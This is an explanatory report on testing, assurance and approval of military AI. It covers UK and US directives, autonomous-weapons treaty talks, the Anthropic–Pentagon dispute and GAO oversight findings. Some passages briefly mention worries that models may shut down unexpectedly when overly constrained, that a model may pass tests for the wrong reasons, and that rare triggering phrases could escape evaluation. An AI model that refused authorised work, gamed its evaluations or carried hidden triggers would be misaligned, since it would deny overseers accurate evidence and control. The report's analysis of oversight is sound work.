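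Naming people in advance doesn't guarantee that blaming them would be fair. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could justly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon, and that using one would therefore be unethical. War crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, so an honest mistake with a machine may leave no individual guilty, although the state can still be responsible. One reply is that commanders who use a system with a known error rate accept responsibility for its errors, as they do for shells that fall short. This seems right where good tests have established the rate, but much less convincing where nobody knew it. Evidence can therefore affect whom it would be fair to blame, although it cannot settle the question.

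### The UK's ethical principles and risk assessment

Something can be lawful and still be a bad idea. The ministry therefore adds five ethical principles to the legal requirements:

- **Human-centricity.** Teams assess the good and bad effects on people throughout the system's life.
- **Responsibility.** Officials establish who answers for the system's outcomes and how people control it.
- **Understanding.** The relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough for their roles.
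- **Bias and harm mitigation.** Those responsible act early to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended bias and harm.
- **Reliability.** The system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The reliability principle translates most directly into tests. Teams must set performance targets for the operating context and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must also limit what the system can do, for example by area, time or function. The principle of understanding also depends on tests, because the ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain why a network made a particular decision and relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk.

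Teams apply the principles through an ethical risk assessment, which they must carry out at the start of a project and whenever a material change might alter the risks. *How can the MOD AI Principles help me*, a training tool made with Dstl, explains where to begin. Teams first consider the ethical risks of the activity itself, with or without AI, and then what AI adds. They answer five questions: what they want to achieve, why they are using AI, whom it might affect, where people will use it, and how it might fail. They also weigh the consequences of not using AI. Without the truck tool, for example, tired analysts might miss an ambulance's markings.

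In the stakeholder step, the team identifies everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it, and assesses the impact on each group. The directive expressly includes civilians and the targets of military action. If the system has several levels of autonomy, the team must assess each one. The team considers effects on physical safety, political freedom, livelihoods, culture, health, food, the environment and access to information. It treats harm to people separately from the intended military effect, and the benefits of using AI must outweigh the wider harm.

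This step can reveal harms that no detection test would measure. If local drivers learn that a drone sometimes mistakes lorries for army trucks, they may stop delivering food, even if the artillery never hits a lorry. The brigade could check for this by comparing deliveries before and after the drones arrive. However, the step seldom consults the people most at risk. A team can interview its analysts, but it can hardly ask villagers behind enemy lines what error rate they would accept, so somebody else has to judge for them.

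The team then rates the risk by its likelihood and impact, and higher ratings need more senior approval. AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention. The rating covers residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". A team could therefore give the truck tool a low rating because analysts check every flag. That rating would be unjustified if an experiment showed that the analysts accept half of the wrong flags. Reviewers should ask for evidence about each safeguard that lowers the rating.

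The principles are less rigid than the law. The directive allows trade-offs between ethical risks and operational effectiveness, provided that a responsible officer identifies and manages them, but it requires teams to halt development or use when the ethical risks are unacceptable, such as when severe harm is already occurring. Urgent projects may handle risk differently, but according to the training tool, acting faster than an opponent gives no strategic advantage if the action is stupid.

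### What surveys of the public can show

Public opinion matters to assurance partly because parliaments fund weapons and can refuse to. It may also matter legally, since some campaigners argue that public opposition shows that autonomous weapons offend the "public conscience" referred to in the Martens clause.

Polls by the company Ipsos are often cited. In late 2020, Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It described weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, distinguished them from existing drones, and asked how people felt about their use in war. About three in five opposed it and one in five supported it. Roughly two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half said that the weapons would be unaccountable.

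With so many respondents, chance is a minor source of error, and the wording of the question matters more. The question did not mention a tested error rate, a restricted area or the likely alternative, and it told people that the United Nations was reviewing the "moral implications" of such weapons. The survey's sponsor wanted the weapons banned. Ipsos used online panels, which in poorer countries tend to over-represent educated people in cities. The survey also predates the public's experience of chatbots and most of the drone warfare in Ukraine.

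People give different answers when they know more about the situation. In two survey experiments that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so. He concluded that claims about public opinion of unfamiliar weapons should be modest.

The Ipsos result is good evidence of widespread unease about machines that kill without human intervention, and the reasons people gave suggest that better test scores would not remove all of it. The brigade can't use the result to judge whether the public would accept the truck tool, in which people check every flag, or to set an error rate for ambulances. A more useful survey would describe the tool accurately, give randomly chosen groups different facts about its errors and safeguards, and measure which facts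 change their answers.

### Banning unpredictable weapons or testing them within limits

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks take place under a convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

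*'Killer robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome of the conference a "significant achievement", although she acknowledged that people could take a more negative view. Campaigners thought the conference had merely postponed the problem for two years.

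Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and for a separate ban on those that target people. It would allow others with limits on their targets, where and how long they operate, and the situations in which forces use them, provided people can supervise them and step in. A missile defence system on a warship far from civilian traffic could meet those conditions.

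"Unpredictable" can mean two things. Nobody may be able to predict which truck a drone will attack first, even if extensive tests show that it attacks only trucks and stays within two square kilometres. Another drone might have an unknown error rate and no reliable boundary. The British directive accepts the first kind of unpredictability, noting that an autonomous system's individual actions may be unpredictable even if its overall activity is not. The ICRC's proposed ban mainly targets the second kind.

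States that oppose new binding rules can point out that the law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. The United States has argued in earlier talks that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians. Some defensive systems must react faster than people can. Human soldiers are unpredictable too. A treaty that the main arms producers don't join might restrain only the states that are already careful.

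Supporters of a ban reply that tests provide little evidence of how a system will behave in conditions an enemy has yet to invent, or when it meets the other side's autonomous systems. They also argue that no level of accuracy would make it right for a machine to decide to kill a person, and that one state's tested limits don't reassure its neighbours, who can't see the tests. The difficulty of verification also counts against a ban, because inspectors might find it hard to tell a supervised drone from an autonomous one if the difference is a software setting.

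The technical evidence supports strict limits on place, time and target, because they keep a weapon close to its test conditions. There is much less support for a weapon that searches a town for days. Technical evidence cannot settle the most basic disagreement between the two camps, which is whether machines should ever target people. Weapons reviewers will probably have to work without a new treaty on the subject until at least 2028.

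### Whether a supplier may restrict lawful military use

In the second dispute, a company set the limits. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used versions of Anthropic's Claude built for national security work, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". The campaign against Iran, in which Central Command used Claude, began the next day.

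Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's reasons the day before the ban, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that select and attack targets without people. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day, and said the Pentagon had declined an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance because, he argued, AI could assemble scattered, legally bought records into a picture of anyone's life, and the law had not caught up. He also accepted that the military makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers.

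The Pentagon mainly objected to a company having authority over its operations. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", and that limits could endanger troops. Elected leaders, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency nobody foresaw when the contract was written. Emil Michael, a senior official, told the court that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon phone the company for permission when it needed an exception. He had also warned in a memo that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation.

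The evidence on that last point favours Anthropic. The court found it undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The restrictions existed only in the contract. The Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

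A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in September, under a different law. By two votes to one, it found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse expects the court to agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

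The fear about design is harder to dismiss than the fear about a remote switch, because it concerns the next model as well as the one already installed. The Pentagon and outside firms test each new version before approving it, but tests of any supplier's model can miss behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that the Pentagon distrusted it, and the two courts disagreed about whether that distrust justified the designation.

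Neither ruling established that a supplier must sell its product for every lawful use. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, so in her view either side could decline to do business with the other. The litigation is about what else the government may do to a company that refuses to allow every lawful use.

Whether using a system is lawful can depend on how reliable it is. If a model can't tell soldiers from civilians, using it to choose targets without human checks would probably be unlawful. A supplier and a military could therefore agree to forbid unlawful attacks and still disagree about who decides whether the evidence of reliability is good enough. The supplier knows more about how its model was trained and tends to fail, while the military knows the mission, can test the model on secret data, and has to answer for the result.

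A supplier's warning that its product isn't ready deserves weight, since the supplier gives up business by making it. But Amodei's statement contains no error rates, and Michael's memorandum, as the court describes it, is about whether to trust Anthropic, not whether Claude could control a weapon safely. Tests that both sides could examine would help settle the dispute over weapons but would do little to settle the one over surveillance, because Anthropic's main objection there would apply even to a system that worked perfectly.

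## How evidence reaches the people who decide

Few of the people who approve a military AI system read its test reports. A minister or general usually gets a summary of a page or two. Officials signed off the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session. Whoever writes the summary therefore has a lot of influence over the decision, which can be bad even when the technical file is sound.

### What a short brief has to keep

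Suppose the brigade's analysts, using version 3 of the truck tool, watch test footage of 500 military trucks and 1,500 other vehicles. They report 470 of the trucks and wrongly report 30 of the other vehicles as trucks. An official could truthfully write that they were "97 percent accurate", because they were right about 1,940 of the 2,000 vehicles. But an analyst who reported nothing would have been 75 percent accurate, by being right about the 1,500 other vehicles.

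A brief that replaces the full file needs to keep five things:

- **The exact claim.** Analysts using version 3 report at least 90 of every 100 military trucks.
- **The context.** The claim covers daylight, open ground and villages, with drones filming at a slant.
- **The uncertainty.** The analysts reported 94 percent of the trucks. After allowing for trucks that shared a flight, the testers are 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least 90 percent.
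- **The known failures.** In separate tests, the analysts found only 12 of 40 trucks under nets, and reported two of 60 ambulances as military trucks.
- **When the claim lapses.** It lapses on 31 March, or earlier if the supplier changes the model or the unit changes its cameras or filming height.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936, calls for much of this in scattered places. Teams must tell operators and risk owners which operating context the AI is intended for. Developers must disclose a model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses when they supply it. Models should also give measures of uncertainty that different stakeholders can understand, which may require different versions for different readers. A fixed expiry date would be a useful addition, for the same reasons as with AI agents.

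A system card could hold all five items, but it is too long for most senior readers.

### One result for three readers

The same hypothetical test could produce these three briefs.

A summary for the commander could read, "In daylight tests, with drones filming at a slant, your analysts using version 3 of the tool reported 94 of every 100 trucks, and we are 95 percent confident that the true figure is at least 90. They missed most trucks under nets, and on roads where military trucks are rare, about half of their reports could be wrong. You should not rely on the tool at night, on footage shot from overhead, after 31 March, or after any change to the software or cameras."

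The statement for the regulator reads, "The evidence supports a detection rate of at least 90 percent, at 95 percent confidence, for version 3 in daylight and at slanted camera angles. Analysts wrongly reported two of 60 ambulances, and the true error rate could be as high as one in ten, so the evidence does not support a claim that it is low. We therefore request approval for exercises only, until 31 March or any change to the model, camera or filming height."

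The parliamentary committee could receive this summary: "The Army is trying out software that helps analysts find military trucks in drone video during daylight exercises. In tests, analysts using it found more than nine in ten trucks but mistook two of 60 ambulances for military trucks, so the Army is not using it to direct fire. Approval to use the software ends on 31 March, or earlier if the software or cameras change. A named officer will answer to the committee for any extension."

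The warning about rare trucks comes from the base rate. If 1,000 vehicles include only 20 military trucks, the analysts will correctly report about 19 of them and wrongly report about 20 other vehicles as military trucks.

The committee's version leaves out the nets because an enemy could learn from a public document how to defeat the tool. The ministry wants teams to communicate evidence as openly as security allows, so the committee could hear about the nets in private. Secrecy would be a poor reason to leave out the ambulances, since that result would embarrass the Army more than it would help an enemy. Someone outside the project should compare all three briefs with the file, because a team that wants approval may shorten the bad news more than the good.

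### How readers interpret words and numbers

Direct research on how officials read summaries of AI assurance is scarce, but studies of intelligence and medicine give some guidance.

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to such phrases. They largely agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most others. A brief that calls the truck tool "highly reliable" could therefore lead one commander to expect one miss in 100 and another to expect one in ten.

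Readers can misunderstand numbers too. In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to estimate how likely patients with positive test results were to have a disease. The doctors got about 10 percent of the answers right when they were given percentages, and 46 percent, still less than half, when they were given counts of patients. A commander judging how many truck reports to believe faces the same kind of problem, which is a good reason to write "about half of the reports could be wrong" and leave out the false-alarm rate.

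Calling an adviser "extensively tested" made the West Point cadets more willing to change their answers, regardless of the adviser's accuracy. A brief should therefore avoid the phrase unless it includes the test results.

The simplest safeguard is to check that the commander has understood the brief, for example by having them tell the testers when the unit will stop using the tool. If the answer leaves out night or a software update, the brief has failed, even if everything in it was accurate.

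### The British approval chain

Under JSP 936, evidence about the truck tool would go through these steps:

1. **Project team.** The team carries out the ethical risk assessment and rates the overall risk.
2. **Responsible AI Senior Officer.** Each major defence organisation, such as the Army, appoints one of these officers, known as RAISOs, to ensure that its AI projects have appropriate assurance.
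3. **Approval.** Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation. Major risks go to a committee that oversees the whole of defence, and the most serious go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.
4. **Annual statement.** The organisation's executive board sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, which must rest on auditable evidence.

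If the tool's output goes to artillery, it contributes to the use of force. The project would then also have to go to the ministry's AI policy unit if the ethical risk is high enough to need attention at the top of the department.

The official in charge of a project must inform the RAISO if its risk is "medium or high", but the approval scale runs from minor to critical and has no "medium" or "high" rating. A team with a moderate risk would probably be wise to inform the RAISO anyway.

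The directive also covers handovers. When a tool moves from development to operations, the outgoing RAISO must ensure that the new organisation has set up proper accountability, and the new RAISO must understand and accept the risk. Knowledge of a failure can easily get lost in a handover, because the people who saw the ambulance errors stay with the development team.

The directive's chapter on assurance is only five paragraphs long. It tells teams to keep using traditional methods and add ways to deal with what is new about AI. Imprecise requirements, complexity and adaptive behaviour can make the assurance itself less dependable, a problem the ministry calls "assurance risk". Teams must also assure how the AI behaves outside its intended conditions, including when an enemy pushes it out of them, and consider whether it should then shut down safely or keep working.

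According to the chapter, some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. This makes sense for a missed truck, because the analysts may see it on the next pass. It would be dangerous for ambulances if "overall" meant an average across all vehicles. The chapter does not explain how teams should present their evidence to an approver, so a lot depends on the skill of whoever writes the brief.

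### What the 2025 officers' report found

The Ministry of Defence published the directive in November 2024 and described it as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A year later, a report by its RAISOs described how far the ministry's organisations had got towards that state.

All 17 organisations listed in the report, including the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force and the nuclear weapons establishment AWE, had nominated a RAISO, and the RAISOs had submitted assurance statements. More than half of the organisations had introduced training and guidance on AI ethics, and the ministry had produced a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. A panel of internal and external experts, set up in 2021 to advise on AI ethics, had met ten times. A few organisations said they were not yet using AI.

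Every statement raised the need for qualified staff, and the report calls increasing their number the most significant challenge. Some RAISOs relied on technical experts who helped them alongside their main jobs. This had worked for a few projects, but the statements stressed the value of dedicated teams, especially in large organisations with many AI projects. Turning the general policy into guidance for particular uses was still "an ongoing task". The report says the ministry's implementation of responsible AI is at a "formative stage".

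Early examples suggest that it helps to have more junior responsible-AI officers inside military units, much like the people who run accident-reporting programmes. These officers could pass on guidance and report incidents. For the truck tool, such an officer could make sure a rejected ambulance flag reaches someone who can reopen the approval.

The report concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. This is hard to check because the published version does not give the number of AI systems, a breakdown of risk ratings or the number of projects delayed or refused. It also urges the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations" without listing them. These statements are self-assessments, so admissions of shortages are more convincing than reports of success.

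RAISOs are responsible for ensuring that suitable processes and ways of escalating problems exist. They are not responsible for assuring individual systems, and they do not test or certify them. An annual statement is therefore mostly process evidence about an organisation. It could correctly list the Army's RAISO, training course and risk register while the truck tool still mistakes ambulances for trucks. The Second Permanent Under Secretary would need a brief on the tool itself to learn about that problem.

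### The American approval chain

In the United States, evidence about a major weapon passes through several offices with separate powers. The developers and their programme office test the weapon first. The armed services' own operational testers, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, then test it with typical users in realistic conditions.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work for the largest and most sensitive programmes. Congress created the post in 1983 to have new weapons assessed by someone who was not trying to buy them. The director approves operational test plans for the programmes under oversight and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether a weapon works in the hands of its users. By law, a major programme cannot move to full production until the director has reported.

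In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said the office was doing redundant work that the law did not require, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have been redundant, but the cut shrank the office best placed to tell Congress that a system does not work, while the department was trying to field AI faster.

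The law on full production also fits AI software badly. Unlike a missile with a production line, a model that the supplier updates every month has no clear point at which to stop and read a report. A small tool might never come under the director's oversight.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads AI policy for the US Department of Defense. It supplies guidance, training and tools, while the services and agencies do most of the work. In November 2024 the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the office was overdue in producing AI policy and a plan for the department's AI strategy, and that the delay left others unclear about the office's responsibilities.

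In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office had previously reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second-in-command. The move put the office that oversees responsible AI inside the organisation that is trying to develop AI quickly. That could help safety specialists influence designs early, but it could also make it harder for them to object in public.

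### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, which the department last revised publicly in January 2023, requires an extra review for autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

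Such a weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding, each time from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some weapons are exempt, including certain ones that defend a base or ship under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from the original's. These differences are good reasons to treat the earlier evidence as lapsed, although officials still have to decide what counts as substantial.

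The truck tool would not need this review, because a person reports each truck and others decide whether to fire. Agent Network would presumably not need it either, because the department states that it doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. A system that prepares thousands of targets for people to approve could therefore get less attention from senior officials than a single drone that attacks by itself, even if the system's mistakes kill more people.

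On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. By early December there seemed to be no public report of a new version. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publicity, so the current rules are uncertain.

People also disagree about what the update should contain. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and notes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition determines which weapons get the senior review. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggests that the update may relax the rules for less risky systems but keep a person in the loop for lethal ones. Such a rule would be new, because the 2023 directive does not require a person in the loop for every lethal attack.

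### NSPM-11 and its four properties

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies, ordered the update to the directive. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the assurance pillar, agencies must assure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates in line with law and policy.

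| Property | Meaning in the memorandum | What a decision-maker still needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Which conditions, and how many misses count as failure? |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended conditions | What level? Finding 30 percent of trucks under nets is "a level". |
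| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | How do we know that the convoy agent is pursuing the commander's objective? |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and correct it as needed | Can the analysts correct a wrong flag before the artillery fires? |

These are reasonable headings for the claims in an assurance case, but the memorandum sets no thresholds for them. Steerability is probably the hardest to test because it concerns behaviour inside a model, and a model can pass every test for the wrong reasons. None of the four definitions covers whether operators rely on the system to the right degree, which is part of Tate's definition of trustworthiness.

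The wording also leaves a gap, because "designed to be" describes an intention, which developers can satisfy without showing that the design works. The memorandum does require rigorous testing to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. That list omits robustness, steerability and controllability, although agencies must prioritise research on them. An official could close the gap by asking for test evidence on all four properties.

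The assurance pillar also covers control over suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that forces depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help prevent the silent updates that make test evidence out of date. However, a system could meet this requirement and still be wrong half the time.

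The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to send two White House officials standard methods for testing national-security AI. The government will then publish them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the methods are any good.

According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum replaces a policy that put governance first with one that puts speed first. It keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but drops requirements for several layers of review before deployment. The magazine also notes that no dedicated body or reporting requirement enforces the promises on civil liberties, which leaves enforcement to commanders and agency heads. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC is harsher, accusing the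 memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

### What GAO found in October 2026

The GAO's review is the best public evidence of how well the American approval chain works. Officials thought the Defense Department's count of 378 AI uses was probably too low, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. If so, the people at the top of the chain did not know about some systems, and the chain could not work for those.

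Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its restructuring. The 378 uses amount to 126 per staff member, but this ratio exaggerates the problem because the division mainly supports other parts of the department and does not assess every system itself.

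In 2022 the department set itself 64 tasks for putting responsible AI into practice, such as creating tools and processes. By April 2026 it had not finished 29 of them (45 percent). Outsiders can't judge how much this matters for any particular system without knowing which 29 are unfinished.

The department's working-level council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) relays GAO's finding that, during the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that collaboration could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble getting good practices from other organisations while setting up their own oversight. The council has started meeting again, but it has no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it must meet.

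GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in summer 2025 about one AI use each:

- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or had begun to.
- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

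Ten cases are too few to show how common these problems are among 378 or more. The four that had identified no operational risks are still worrying, because GAO examined uses that included automatic target recognition and AI agents. A respondent may have known less than the project's engineers, but if so, the engineers' knowledge was not reaching the people responsible for oversight.

Some respondents described obstacles that more staff would only partly remove. The Marine Corps could not use the responsible-AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data and algorithms used in suppliers' proprietary models.

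GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both but may not act on them quickly. GAO had asked in an earlier review for a timeline for defining the department's AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. GAO now wants Congress to consider requiring the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

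### The argument over speed

In its January 2026 strategy, the department treats delay as a danger in itself. It argues that adversaries are also developing military AI, so forces that wait for better assurance may have to fight without tools that could have protected them. The department calls for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing and aims to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of public release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. These include the department's own policies on responsible AI but not the operational test report that Congress requires for a major weapon.

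The strategy also redefined responsible AI to include using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military use. Removing those restrictions provides no evidence of how often a model is wrong.

People who want to field military AI faster have some good evidence, but they have no measurement of the harm that delay does. In the DASH experiments, AI tools drafted plans far faster than people. The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly an enemy can change its methods, so a tool that spends two years in testing could be obsolete when it arrives. But DASH took place in simulations, the figures from the Iran campaign mainly show how fast forces used AI, and nobody has published an estimate of how many soldiers died because a tool arrived late.

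Critics can point to the vacant posts, the unfinished tasks and the cuts to the test office as signs that the department is fielding systems faster than it evaluates them. They can also cite the Patriot shootdowns, which followed warnings that nobody had acted on in time. Their evidence has a similar gap. It shows that evaluators are short-staffed, but it doesn't identify a system that did harm because the department skipped a test. The strike on the school in Minab may be such a case, but the Pentagon has not published its findings.

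A made-up example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose three months of testing would reveal whether the truck tool has a serious fault. If it has none, using it saves two lives a month, and if it has one, using it costs five. If the probability of a fault is p, then using the tool during the test saves, on average,

2(1 − p) − 5p

lives a month. This is positive when p is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. Someone who thinks serious faults are rare should field the tool now, and someone who thinks a third of such tools have one should wait.

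Evaluators are needed to estimate p, so cutting their number makes it harder to know when speed is justified. The formula also gives all lives equal weight, although the tool may mostly save soldiers while its errors kill civilians. Testers can't decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, because it is a legal and moral question.

Some argue that assurance also speeds up adoption. The department's 2022 plan argued that responsible AI builds trust and so reduces hesitation, and the British officers' report says JSP 936 has helped teams proceed with more confidence. This is plausible, since a pilot who distrusts an AI assistant may switch it off. But both claims come from the organisations that wrote the policies, without figures on how long projects took before and after the policies took effect.

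Some testing can be finished within a 30-day target. If the brigade already has labelled footage, it can run a new model on all of it overnight. Finding out whether analysts catch the new model's mistakes takes much longer, because it requires a trial in which people work full shifts with the model. In the meantime, the brigade could use the new version to suggest where analysts should look, without passing its flags to the artillery until the trial is over.

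The Barrier Removal Board could work similarly. Each waiver could record which test the department has skipped, which claim now lacks support, who accepted the risk and when someone will run the test. The commander who receives the system would then at least know what has not been tested.
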